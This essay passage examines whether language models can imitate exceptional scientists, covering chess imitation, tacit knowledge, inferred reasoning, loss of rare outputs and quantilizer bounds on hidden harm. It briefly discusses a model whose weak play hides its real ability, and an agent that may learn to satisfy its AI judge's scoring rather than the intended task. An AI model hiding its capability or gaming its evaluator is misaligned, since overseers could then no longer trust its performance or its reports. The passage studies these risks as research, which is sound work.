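A model could recognize the exceptional author in the ten-step example and still be unable to do what she does. If it made each right move 10 percent of the time when writing as her, it would complete the sequence once in 10 billion attempts, even if the prompt clearly identified her.

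Chess models show both sides of this distinction. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small model on the moves of 16 million games without giving it the players' ratings. A simple classifier using the model's internal state could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with about 90 percent accuracy, compared with 69 percent when it used the internal state of an untrained network. Karvonen then calculated the average difference between the model's internal states in games by strong and weak players, and added this difference to the model's internal state as it played.

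In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the model's win rate against a weak chess program from 17 to 43 percent. The random moves had probably made the games look like ones between poor players, so the model played in the same style. In normal games, the win rate rose only from 70 to 72 percent. The average game in the training data was already better than the model could play, so imitating better players could help it only a little.

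Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied the opposite case, a model imitating players worse than itself. The model, Maia-2, predicts the move a human with a given rating would play. The researchers picked positions where Maia-2 blundered when set to a low rating but found the best move when set to a high one. Its internal state contained nearly the same information about threats and other chess concepts at every setting. Retraining only the final layer, which turns that information into a move, raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. A weak performance can therefore hide a lot of ability, although the researchers had selected positions that they knew the model could solve.

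Maia-2 puts everyone rated 2000 or above in one group, so its highest setting imitates a mixture of strong and world-class players. *Chessformer* (2026) introduces its successor, which takes the exact rating as input and predicts 57.1 percent of human moves, up from 52.0 percent. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) describes another extension, Maia4All, which adapts to an individual player from as few as 20 games. It learns the player's style, which is easier to copy than strength.

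Scientists are harder to imitate than chess players. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, collected papers by 217 AI researchers. They showed models a researcher's earlier papers and asked them to approach a problem from that person's latest topic in the same way. Showing the models another researcher's papers made their answers less like what the person had actually written, but showing them the person's own papers brought the answers no closer than showing them none. GPT-5.1 scored 3.64 out of 5 for similarity when it saw no papers and 3.62 when it saw the researcher's own, and the other three models in the main comparison also scored slightly lower with the papers.

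Three senior PhD students read 100 answers from each of two models and checked whether the researcher's way of thinking had carried over to the new topic. They judged that it had in 2 percent of GPT-5.1's answers and none of Qwen-3's. Most of the rest copied specific methods from the earlier papers or contained failed attempts to transfer the thinking. The students agreed with each other only moderately, and "way of thinking" is a vague criterion.

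Gu and colleagues also trained two smaller models on all the researchers together, with a profile to identify each one. The models' wording moved closer to that of the real papers, but their scores for following each researcher's usual premises and logic fell. Gu and colleagues conclude that training on everyone at once averages away what is distinctive about each person. Scale may partly explain this, since the models had only 8 billion parameters and the researchers averaged about 16 papers each.

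## Reasoning and skill that scientists did not write down

Scientific papers leave out much of the thinking behind them. This may be one reason the models in Gu and colleagues' study gained so little from reading a researcher's earlier work. Papers also leave out practical skills, sometimes because the people who have them can't describe them. A model that learns from text has to reconstruct the missing thinking and skills or do without them, and a reconstruction can work well without resembling anything a human did.

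### The missing guess

The biologist Peter Medawar, who won a Nobel Prize in 1960, answered yes to the title question of his BBC talk *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964). He meant that papers misrepresent how their authors thought, not that scientists make up results. A typical biology paper presents its results as if its authors had gathered facts with no idea what they would find, and leaves what the facts might mean to the discussion section.

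According to Medawar, research starts with a guess. The guess determines which experiments a scientist does and which observations seem relevant. The scientist then works out what would follow if the guess were right, and checks whether it does. Logic governs the checking, but there is no logical method for coming up with the guess. Medawar wanted scientists to put the discussion first in their papers and to admit that hypotheses arrive along "uncharted by-ways of thought".

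Training on papers therefore gives a model many examples of testing a hypothesis and few of finding one. Medawar's reform would help only a little, because readers would learn what the hypothesis was but not where it came from or how many others the scientist had already dropped. Medawar offered no data. Scientists do sometimes describe their thinking in letters, notebooks and memoirs, but they publish far more papers.

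### Building a laser from instructions

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, skill or judgement that people use but haven't put, or can't put, into words. He summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most cyclists can't explain how they keep their balance, and a beginner who read a correct explanation would still fall off.

The sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge in physics by interviewing scientists who were trying to build a new kind of gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure (*The TEA Set*, Collins, 1974). At that pressure, an electric discharge tends to collapse into a spark instead of spreading evenly through the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory had solved this problem in 1968 and announced the solution in 1970. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simplest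 version could build another in a few days.

In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to there or in North America had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was already considerable. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build one.

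Secrecy was part of the reason. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

Scientists also left things out because they didn't know what mattered. One laser worked only because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then considered insignificant. Another laboratory supplied equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which one group found impossible. But a second British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Articles couldn't explain how the device operated because nobody understood it. One scientist had four theories, which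 contradicted each other.

Personal contact didn't guarantee success either, since many attempts failed even after a visit. Collins doesn't rule out building the laser without help. One British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version, so a strong group could rediscover much of what the articles omitted.

### Pork fat and patience

In a later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000), the missing skill concerned a single measurement. The Q in the title is a crystal's quality factor, which has nothing to do with the Q of Sinatra and colleagues. It measures how slowly a vibration dies away. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, its vibration shrinks to 37 percent of its original size after

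quality factor / (πf) seconds.

Physicists wanted sapphire with a high quality factor for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. A group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for about 20 years, but until 1999 nobody elsewhere had got above about 50 million. In a small crystal that vibrates 40,000 times a second, the vibration takes 53 minutes to fall to about 37% of its starting amplitude at the higher value, and less than seven minutes at the lower.

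The experimenters hang the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it vibrating with an electric field, switch off the field and follow the decay with a laser. Friction anywhere drains energy, so mistakes nearly always make the result too low.

Members of a Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow, but they still got no high value. The Russian left a crystal behind, and the team tried 20 ways of hanging it over three weeks without getting much above 20 million. He then checked his notebooks and told them the crystal was worse than he had said. The team continued because they had watched him work and trusted him. In June 1999, after another week with him in Glasgow, they measured more than 100 million. They got a similar result with sapphire grown in America, so the high value did not depend on Russian crystals.

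Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that scientists can pick up by working together. The examples in the table come from both of his studies, and several fit more than one row.

| Kind | Why it is missing from the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The author holds it back, or the journal has no room for it | Details that laser builders didn't volunteer |
| Mismatched salience | The author doesn't think to mention it, and the reader doesn't think to ask | Hanging the crystal from a very short thread |
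| Ostensive | Showing conveys it, but words don't | How much grease to leave on the thread |
| Unrecognized | The author doesn't know that it matters | The inductance of the transformer |
| Uncognizable | People don't know how they do it | Speaking grammatically |

A book by the Moscow group mentioned greasing the thread, for example with pork fat, but couldn't explain exactly how much to use. The thread sticks and slips with too little grease, and the crystal wobbles with too much. The Russian visitor sometimes greased the thread by running it across his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow team found that this worked with only some people's skin.

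The team thought patience was the most important thing they had learned. They used to accept a value after getting it several times in one morning, while their visitor would keep making tiny adjustments for days. Collins suggests that papers should report how many attempts a result took and how many it still takes. Without such figures, a model trained on papers has little evidence that a good experimenter would try again after 99 failures.

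Scientists could also reach the result without personal contact. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had matched the Russian values independently, using tungsten wire.

### What text can carry

Collins later grouped tacit knowledge into three broader kinds. The first is knowledge that people could write down or demonstrate but haven't, which covers every row of the table except the last. The second is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. The third belongs to a community, such as the unwritten habits that let cyclists and drivers share a road, and people acquire it by living in that community.

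Knowledge that people could write down may appear in a later or more detailed document. A few years after the laser's announcement, one article gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory decided to build from this article, but first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances.

Bodily skill is hard to learn from text, but a system that does mathematics or writes software has little need for it. Community knowledge seems easier to learn from text than Collins expected. In 2000 he wrote that people can pass on abilities such as speaking grammatically only through apprenticeship and unconscious emulation. Language models learned to write grammatically from text alone, without personal contact, though one could call their training a form of unconscious emulation.

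### Yudkowsky's dilemma

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related argument in 2022. He argued that words record only the surface of human thought, and that what happens underneath can't go into any dataset. He concluded that it is hard, and probably impossible, to build a powerful system purely by imitating what people write. He allowed that a system might become capable enough to contain an intelligence of its own that works out what the humans are doing, but said it would then no longer really be imitating human thought.

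If he is right, a system built on a human-like prior will be either weak or not very human. The argument holds only if a model can't get the missing thought from text and whatever fills the gap won't be human.

Yudkowsky's later essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), gives a reason to doubt that text is so limiting. Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone can easily multiply 89 by 97 and write down the product, 8,633, followed by the two primes. A model that has seen only 8,633 must factor it to predict what comes next. Similarly, a model must predict results that scientists copied from their instruments. Training therefore continues to reward improvement beyond the ability of the people who wrote the text. It also rewards inferring the thoughts behind a passage, just as it rewards inferring the latent author.

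Rewarding a model for doing something doesn't mean it will learn to do it. Yudkowsky accepts that language models won't learn to factor large numbers this way, and one commenter on the essay points out that we can't infer much about a real system's score from the best possible score. If only a few words in a passage depend on the hidden reasoning, the reward can also be tiny, as it was for recognizing the exceptional author in the ten-step example.

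Predicting text also doesn't require a model to reproduce the writer's reasoning. If two lines of thought lead to the same words, the model can use either. Yudkowsky says it would be surprising if models trained this way ended up thinking as humans do, and he expects the difference to be large.

### Inferring the hidden thoughts

Developers can also write out the missing thoughts and add them to the training data. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, did this with web pages about mathematics. They split each page into short chunks and asked a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to supply the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each chunk. They then trained a small model (1.1 billion parameters) on the pages and the inferred thoughts.

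| Training data | Score on MATH, a test of competition problems |
|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of web text, repeated | 5.7 percent |
| 8 billion tokens of web text, without repetition | 11.2 percent |
| Paraphrases of the 480 million tokens, with reasoning steps added | 19.4 percent |
| The 480 million tokens with inferred thoughts | 25.4 percent |

The inferred thoughts helped more than about 17 times as much distinct text did. But the paraphrases had already produced more than two-thirds of the gain over repeated text, so much of the benefit may have come from the stronger model's own mathematical ability, which has little to do with what the people who wrote the web pages were thinking.

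Ruan and colleagues reduced this dependence in a second experiment. After a short start on thoughts from GPT-4o-mini, the small model proposed four possible thoughts for each chunk of new text, and a program chose one at random according to their weights. If Z is the thought and X is the text, the weight is

w = p(Z) × p(X | Z) / q(Z | X).

Here p(Z) is the probability of the thought before the model sees the text, p(X | Z) is the probability of the text given the thought, and q(Z | X) is the probability that the model proposes the thought after seeing the text. Suppose there are only two candidate thoughts, with equal p(Z) and equal q(Z | X), but the text is four times as probable given the first as given the second. The program then chooses the first 80 percent of the time. Ruan and colleagues trained a new model on the chosen thoughts, used it to propose better ones, and repeated the process.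 Scores on MATH improved for at least three rounds.

So a model can recover useful reasoning that a text leaves out, even when most of the thoughts are its own. However, the formula doesn't check whether the author had the chosen thought. It favours simple thoughts that predict the text well, while real thinking includes false starts. The missing steps in these web pages were mostly standard mathematics, which other texts explain. The thoughts that led Einstein to relativity would be much harder to infer, because no other text had explained them yet.

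### Learning by practice

Models can also acquire reasoning by trying problems whose answers a program can check. In one common reinforcement learning method, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. If one of eight attempts is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 1/8. The right attempt is 7/8 above it, so the model becomes more likely to reason that way again. Ruan and colleagues note that developers have used such rewards successfully in mathematics and programming, and some systems trained this way have made discoveries.

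This training depends on the model succeeding occasionally. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, about 8 percent of groups of eight attempts contain a success, compared with one group in 125,000 if it solves the problem once in a million attempts. Success on easier problems can make harder ones more accessible, but if the original model would almost never make a discovery, the training has no successful attempts to start from.

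In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) point out that a paper compresses the research behind it and loses many details, so anyone who repeats the work has to fill the gaps. They made 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers, removing one results figure from a paper for each task. An agent had an hour and a share of one chip to reproduce the figure, usually with a smaller experiment. Because research rarely comes with an automatic check, another AI model scored each attempt against a list of criteria.

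They trained Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters, to direct a much larger coding model. Before training, it had the lowest scores of all the agents they compared. Afterwards it beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73 percent of the machine learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60 percent of tasks from other sciences, which were new to it. On the new tasks, its average score was 6 percent higher than Claude's and 8 percent higher than GPT-5.5's.

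Written advice did not produce the same improvement. Falck and colleagues had Claude rewrite GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times, using records of its earlier attempts and the judge's comments. The final instructions identified specific mistakes but hardly raised the scores. Like the Glasgow physicists, Faraday seems to have learned something from practice that the written instructions didn't convey. In one task, a neural network failed to learn a rhythm, and the coding model tried to set its values by hand. Faraday stopped the coding model and found a way to train the network properly, which was the point of the original experiment.

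The scores are only as reliable as the judge. On tasks that Falck and colleagues picked because two versions of the judge disagreed, the rank correlation between the judge and human experts was 0.19, compared with 0.30 between two experts. Assuming no ties, this means the judge ordered a pair of attempts the same way as an expert about 60 percent of the time, and two experts agreed about 65 percent of the time. Agreement may be better on ordinary tasks. Faraday trained on this judge's scores, so it may also have learned whatever this judge scores highly. Experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 comparisons, against about 14 expected by chance, but these were cases in which the judge had already rated Faraday far better.

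The agents may have filled some of the gaps from memory. Every agent did worse on newer papers, and Falck and colleagues suspect this is partly because the models had seen less text about them. The tasks also began with a finished paper, so somebody had already chosen the question and found the answer. Repeating a discovery is much easier than making one, partly because, as with the sapphire, the experimenter knows it can be done.

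### Reasoning that works but isn't human

These experiments weaken Yudkowsky's claim that a model can't get far from text, but they support his point about what a model learns in place of the reasoning that scientists left out. Rewards for correct answers favour any reasoning that produces them, whether or not a person would think that way. Faraday's judge also rewarded faithful experiments and honest conduct, so training may have made Faraday behave more like a good scientist, but that doesn't mean it reasons like a human.

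The difference matters for a quantilizer. Suppose reinforcement learning raises the probability of some line of reasoning from one in a million to one in two, making it 500,000 times as likely. A quantilizer could achieve this only with a q of one in 500,000 or less, and the upper limit on its hidden harm would then be at least 500,000 times the ordinary level. Reinforcement learning makes the same change with no stated limit on the harm.

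If designers then use the trained model as the base distribution, they can choose a mild q such as 0.1, and the limit is again ten times the ordinary level. But "ordinary" now describes the trained model's behaviour instead of people's. We know from long experience roughly how much harm human researchers usually do, but that may be a poor guide to a system that has learned to reason differently, because two systems that give the same answers to every familiar problem can still act very differently on a new one.

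How far the prior moves depends on what the model adds. If the model fills in a standard algebraic step, a reader can recognize and check it, and the prior changes little. A new method found through millions of graded attempts is much further from anything in the human record, though it may be more useful for discovery.

Scientists could narrow the gap by recording more of their work, including abandoned guesses, failed runs and their spoken reasoning at the bench. A model trained on such records would have less to invent. The records would still omit whatever scientists can't put into words, and nobody can now make such records for Newton or Einstein.

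## How trained models lose rare outputs

An unusual line of reasoning that a scientist has written down may never appear in a model's output. The training data may not include it, the model may learn it badly, or the software that picks each token may discard it. Further training can make it less likely, and models that learn from other models' text can lose it entirely. Most of what disappears in these ways is error, so developers accept some of the losses and cause others on purpose.

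### Missing from the data

Suppose a pattern appears in a fraction p of the relevant human writing. The probability that n independent examples contain no instance of it is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

A one-in-a-million pattern therefore has a 37 percent chance of being missing from a million examples and a 5 percent chance of being missing from three million. Models train on trillions of tokens, but n counts only the texts in which the pattern could have appeared. If a field has 2,000 papers, a kind of argument that suits one paper in 1,000 has a 14 percent chance of appearing in none of them.

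*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses an old estimate of the chance that the next example will be one the dataset doesn't contain. That chance is roughly the share of existing examples that occur exactly once. If 50,000 of a million examples occur only once, about 5 percent of new examples will be missing from the dataset.

When the distribution has a heavy tail, the share of examples that occur only once falls slowly as data is added. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) considers a power law in which the i-th most common item has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. With m examples, this share is roughly proportional to m^(1/α − 1). A hundred times as much data cuts it tenfold if α is 2, but by only a third if α is 1.1, which is closer to the value for words.

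A language model can produce an output that is missing from its training data, because it gives some probability to sentences that nobody has written. Every discovery is missing from the data until somebody makes it, so the data needs to contain the kind of reasoning that leads to it.

### Underestimated by the model

A model can also fail to retain a rare pattern that appears in its training data. All the training text adjusts the same parameters, so later batches on other subjects tend to overwrite what the model learned from a rare example, while repetition reinforces common knowledge. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) proposes storing rare knowledge in separate parameters that change only when the model trains on similar text. According to *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025), a model of a given size doesn't learn facts below some threshold frequency, even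 if they appear many times in training.

Larger models recall more rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a study of one model family in which accuracy on rare facts rose with the logarithm of model size. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that models also memorize faster as training continues. After a switch to new data, the largest one-layer model learned some sequences from one exposure.

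It is hard to test whether a model gives rare text the right probability, because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) avoided this problem by training a model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treating its output as an artificial language, so they could calculate the exact probability of any sentence. They then trained other models on a million sentences from this language and tested them on 500,000 new ones.

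The models gave most of the new sentences too low a probability, and the error was worse for rarer sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error, but the error levelled off above zero. The missing probability went to nonsense rather than to common sentences. When LeBrun and colleagues garbled the test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing tokens, the model gave the garbled versions too high a probability.

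Any imperfect model must underestimate the probability of some sentences. If P is the true probability of a sentence and M is the model's, the average of log M − log P over sentences from the true language is never above zero, and it equals zero only if the model is perfect. The informative results are that the models underestimated rare sentences most and gave nonsense too much probability. The models were tiny by current standards, and LeBrun and colleagues warn that their artificial language probably had less structure than a real one.

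Continuous diffusion language models, a newer kind that refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token, have a similar problem. *GRAFT* (2026) found that they used common words about as often as people do but used too few rare ones. The shortage of the rarest words was as bad with 652 million parameters as with 105 million. Some of the missing probability went to non-words, which appeared at about twice the rate in human text. Standard quality scores did not reveal the shortage, partly because common words dominate them.

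If a model gives a valuable idea a tenth of its true human probability, a quantilizer that relies on selection alone needs a q one-tenth as large to reach it, which raises the upper limit on the quantilizer's hidden harm tenfold.

### Removed by the sampling rule

Even if the model gives a rare step the right probability, the software that draws tokens may exclude it. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced a widely used rule called nucleus sampling. It keeps the smallest set of most probable next tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, such as 90 percent. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the probabilities of the tokens it kept so that they total 1.

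The table compares this with lowering the temperature, for five invented options.

| Option | Model's probability | Nucleus sampling, 90 percent | Temperature of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 percent | 63 percent | 83 percent |
| B | 25 percent | 26 percent | 14 percent |
| C | 10 percent | 11 percent | 2.3 percent |
| D | 4 percent | 0 | 0.37 percent |
| E | 1 percent | 0 | 0.023 percent |

If E is the brilliant step, the lower temperature makes it 43 times rarer, but 10,000 attempts would still have a 90 percent chance of including it at least once. Nucleus sampling gives E zero probability, so it would never appear in any number of attempts. A quantilizer applied afterward can't make E possible again, because it multiplies probabilities by at most 1/q, which leaves zero unchanged.

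In the earlier example of a paper with 20 choices, 38 percent of samples contained exactly one unusual choice. With nucleus sampling at a 90 percent threshold, none would, because the conventional option at each choice has a 95 percent probability and reaches the threshold by itself.

In real text, the rule is less likely to eliminate an unusual idea because it removes individual tokens. An unusual proposal can begin with ordinary words such as "we could", and the model may then assign a fairly high probability to the words that follow. The idea is lost only if every way of expressing it includes a token that the rule has removed.

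Holtzman and colleagues had good reason to cut the tail of unlikely tokens. At each step, tens of thousands of tokens each have a very small probability, but together they are sampled too often. When GPT-2 continued a news story about unicorns in the Andes with the tail left in, it soon produced "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor who said, "Lunch, marge." If each token has a 1 percent chance of being nonsense, only 13 percent of 200-token passages contain none.

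In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove that discarding tokens below some probability can guarantee that every remaining token is possible in the true language. Roughly, if the model never overestimates a token's probability by more than a certain amount, any token it rates above that amount must have a true probability above zero. But this rule can also discard good tokens, so Finlayson and colleagues developed a method that uses a known source of model error to identify some unlikely tokens that are safe to keep.

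This loss is the easiest to reverse. Anyone who controls the sampling software can raise the threshold to 100 percent without retraining the model, but doing so brings back the nonsense along with the rare good steps.

### Less variety after preference tuning

Developers usually train a language model further on people's judgements of which answers are better. This is called preference tuning, and it often includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. If D(a) is the original probability of answer a, r(a) its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of this training gives each answer a probability proportional to

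D(a) × e^(r(a)/β).

Suppose a model gives an unusual answer 20 percent of the time and the usual answer 80 percent of the time. With β = 0.5, tuning lowers the unusual answer's probability to 3 percent if raters score it one point below the usual answer, and raises it to 65 percent if they score it one point above. Tuning can therefore make rare good answers more common if raters recognize that they are good.

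Finished models write with less variety than people. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) finds less diverse use of rare and specialized words in machine text than in human text across all nine datasets it compares. In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), the phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the machine-written collection and 870 times in the human one. These comparisons can't separate the effect of tuning from the effects of fitting and sampling.

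In *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known study of whole answers, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored the similarity of two answers by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. Answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Different models also gave similar answers to the same request, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

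These results don't show how much of the similarity comes from tuning. The main test used nucleus sampling with a 90 percent threshold, which itself removes rare continuations. With a different sampling rule and a temperature of 2, 61 percent of pairs still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues also found that automated raters matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about which answer was better. A model tuned on such raters' scores could easily lose answers that only some people like.

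Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests are a poor baseline, since any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

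Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the claim that the metaphors about time formed just two clusters. In the original researchers' data, 90 percent of the answers compared time to a river, but there were 144 different comparisons in all, including the river. The rare answers had become very rare but had not disappeared. It is also unclear whether people would give more varied answers, because the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

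Prompting restores some of the variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of the classifiable answers to about 35 percent. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could be due to chance. Asking for a list may work better. Some models offered several metaphors without being asked, and 26 of the 37 comparisons in the new data appeared only in such lists.

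Jiang and colleagues argue that developers should also preserve variety during training, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Jiang's team did not test any way of doing so. A developer who has kept the model from before tuning can still use its wider distribution, but outsiders may not have access to that model.

### Model collapse

The losses can compound if each new model learns from the previous one's output. Suppose a pattern appears once in a million examples, and each generation copies the frequencies it finds in a million examples drawn from the generation before. The pattern has a 37 percent chance of disappearing in the first generation and an 84 percent chance of disappearing within ten. Once it is gone, this kind of model gives it a probability of zero, so it can't return.

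In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a continuation of every passage, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models mostly wrote more typical text than the first, but they also made errors that the first would never have made. Keeping a random 10 percent of the original text in the training data limited the damage to a minor loss of accuracy.

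The software in this experiment searched for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so it probably also removed rare text from each generation.

A normal curve provides the simplest mathematical example. Draw n numbers from it, calculate their mean and their average squared distance from that mean, and draw the next n numbers from a curve with those two values. The calculated mean always lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the expected variance shrinks by a factor of

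1 − 1/n

in each generation. With n = 100, 37 percent of the variance remains after 100 generations, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37. A value that started three standard deviations above the mean is now about five above it if the mean has stayed put, and values at least that high have gone from about one in 740 to one in 3 million. In practice the mean also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation, so one tail may survive while the other disappears.

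Shumailov and colleagues prove a slightly different result. They divide by n − 1 instead of n, which corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant. The variance still goes to zero with probability 1. The expected variance stays constant because a few runs have enormous variance, which offsets the shrinking variance in nearly all the others.

### What keeping the human data does

These calculations assume that developers discard the old data after each generation, which they have no reason to do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. Error on the original stories rose from one generation to the next when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

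They also proved a limit for linear regression. If E is the error of the first model, which learned from real data, the error after n generations is

E × n if new data replaces old, and E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if all data accumulates.

The noise that generation i adds affects only a fraction 1/i of the data, so it adds only 1/i² as much squared error. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original in the first case and 1.63 times in the second. In the second case, it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original.

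But a model can lose rare outputs even when its average error is limited. In another experiment, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on photographs of faces and kept all the data. The later models still produced both men and women, but the faces no longer seemed to have glasses or accessories.

By 2025, much of the dispute over model collapse concerned what the term meant. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, including rising average error, shrinking variance and the disappearance of rare data. They predict that average error will not grow without limit, because real data stays available and training sets keep growing. They also expect models to lose some rare real data, but say it is unclear how much or how quickly.

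Two papers have weakened the case that collapse is inevitable. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) shows that when normal curves are fitted repeatedly, the share of real data can shrink towards zero without causing collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from each other. It finds that a model can avoid collapse even if it trains only on synthetic data, provided none of that data comes from an unstable source, either directly or through other models.

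*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data ends up worse than one trained only on real data, even if it avoids collapse. For exceptional work, it matters more how long a rare group of outputs survives. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) tries to forecast this by estimating the chance that a model's coverage of such a group will fall below a set fraction of its original level within a given number of training rounds.

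Keeping the archive is enough to make this loss reversible for past science, because developers can train a new model on Einstein's papers however much synthetic text exists. Future science also depends on people continuing to produce original work. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) argues that the debate should consider what this work costs them and whether AI systems leave them any reason to do it.

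### Rare and valuable, or rare and wrong

Whether trimming is worthwhile depends on how well someone can check the results. In the earlier example of a paper with 20 choices, suppose that only one in 1,000 unusual options is valuable and the rest are mistakes. Without trimming, 64 percent of papers contain at least one unusual choice, nearly always a bad one. About one paper in 2,650 has exactly one unusual choice and that choice is valuable. With trimming, every paper is conventional, so the valuable one never appears.

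Trimming rare outputs is better for a chatbot that gives each user one answer. A low temperature has a similar benefit, as it did for the chess models that outplayed the people whose games they learned from. But if a system can generate thousands of proofs and check each one by computer, trimming removes the rare proofs that would be most valuable. Most research falls between these cases, because testing a hypothesis can take months in a laboratory.

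The most serious losses for exceptional science happen before sampling. A developer can quickly switch off nucleus sampling and go back to an untuned model if one exists, but neither change helps if the model never learned a rare way of reasoning because too few people had written it down. Larger models and better training can recover more from existing examples. If there are no examples, someone has to produce them or the model has to discover the reasoning through practice.

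## How far into the tail a human-like prior must reach

A quantilizer can choose only among the drafts its prior produces, so the q it needs depends on how often those drafts succeed. If the prior covers researchers in general, nearly all of its drafts will be like an ordinary author's and very few like an exceptional author's. Those few account for most of the successes only if they succeed more often than ordinary drafts by a larger factor than ordinary drafts outnumber them.

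### Advantage and rarity

Let w be the share of drafts that the prior writes as an exceptional author. Let h_top be the chance that one of these drafts succeeds, and h_typ the chance for a draft by anyone else. If each draft keeps the same latent author throughout, the chance that a draft succeeds is

s = w × h_top + (1 − w) × h_typ.

Exceptional authors supply most of the successes when the first term is larger than the second, which means

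h_top / h_typ > (1 − w) / w.

When w is small, the right-hand side is almost exactly 1/w, so an author who is one in a million must be about a million times as likely as other people to succeed with a given draft.

Suppose w is one in a million and h_top is 1 percent, so exceptional authors produce 10 successes per billion drafts overall. If everyone else succeeds once in a billion drafts, exceptional authors produce 10 of every 11 successes. If everyone else succeeds once in ten million drafts, the others produce 100 successes per billion, and the exceptional authors' share falls to about one tenth. A system that couldn't imitate exceptional authors at all would lose most of its successes in the first case but few in the second.

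General relativity looks more like the first case. Special relativity, which several people had nearly reached, looks more like the second, and highly cited physics papers also seem closer to the second. In the fitted Q model, about one physicist in 730 has a Q of at least 10, but their papers are only about 150 times as likely as other physicists' papers to pass 1,000 citations.

### The q this requires

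In the first case, one draft in 91 million succeeds. A quantilizer that ranks drafts perfectly needs a q of one in 91 million to succeed every time, and the k/q limit on its hidden harm is then 91 million times the ordinary level. In the second case, the required q is one in 9.1 million and the limit is 9.1 million times the ordinary level.

A larger q lowers the limit for each output but also makes success less likely. With q ten times as large as s, only one output in ten succeeds, so a discovery takes ten outputs on average. In general, a discovery takes q/s outputs, each with a limit of k/q, which gives a limit per discovery of

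(q/s) × (k/q) = k/s.

The limit per discovery is the same for every q between s and 1, so selecting less strictly doesn't lower it. Only a prior that succeeds more often lowers it.

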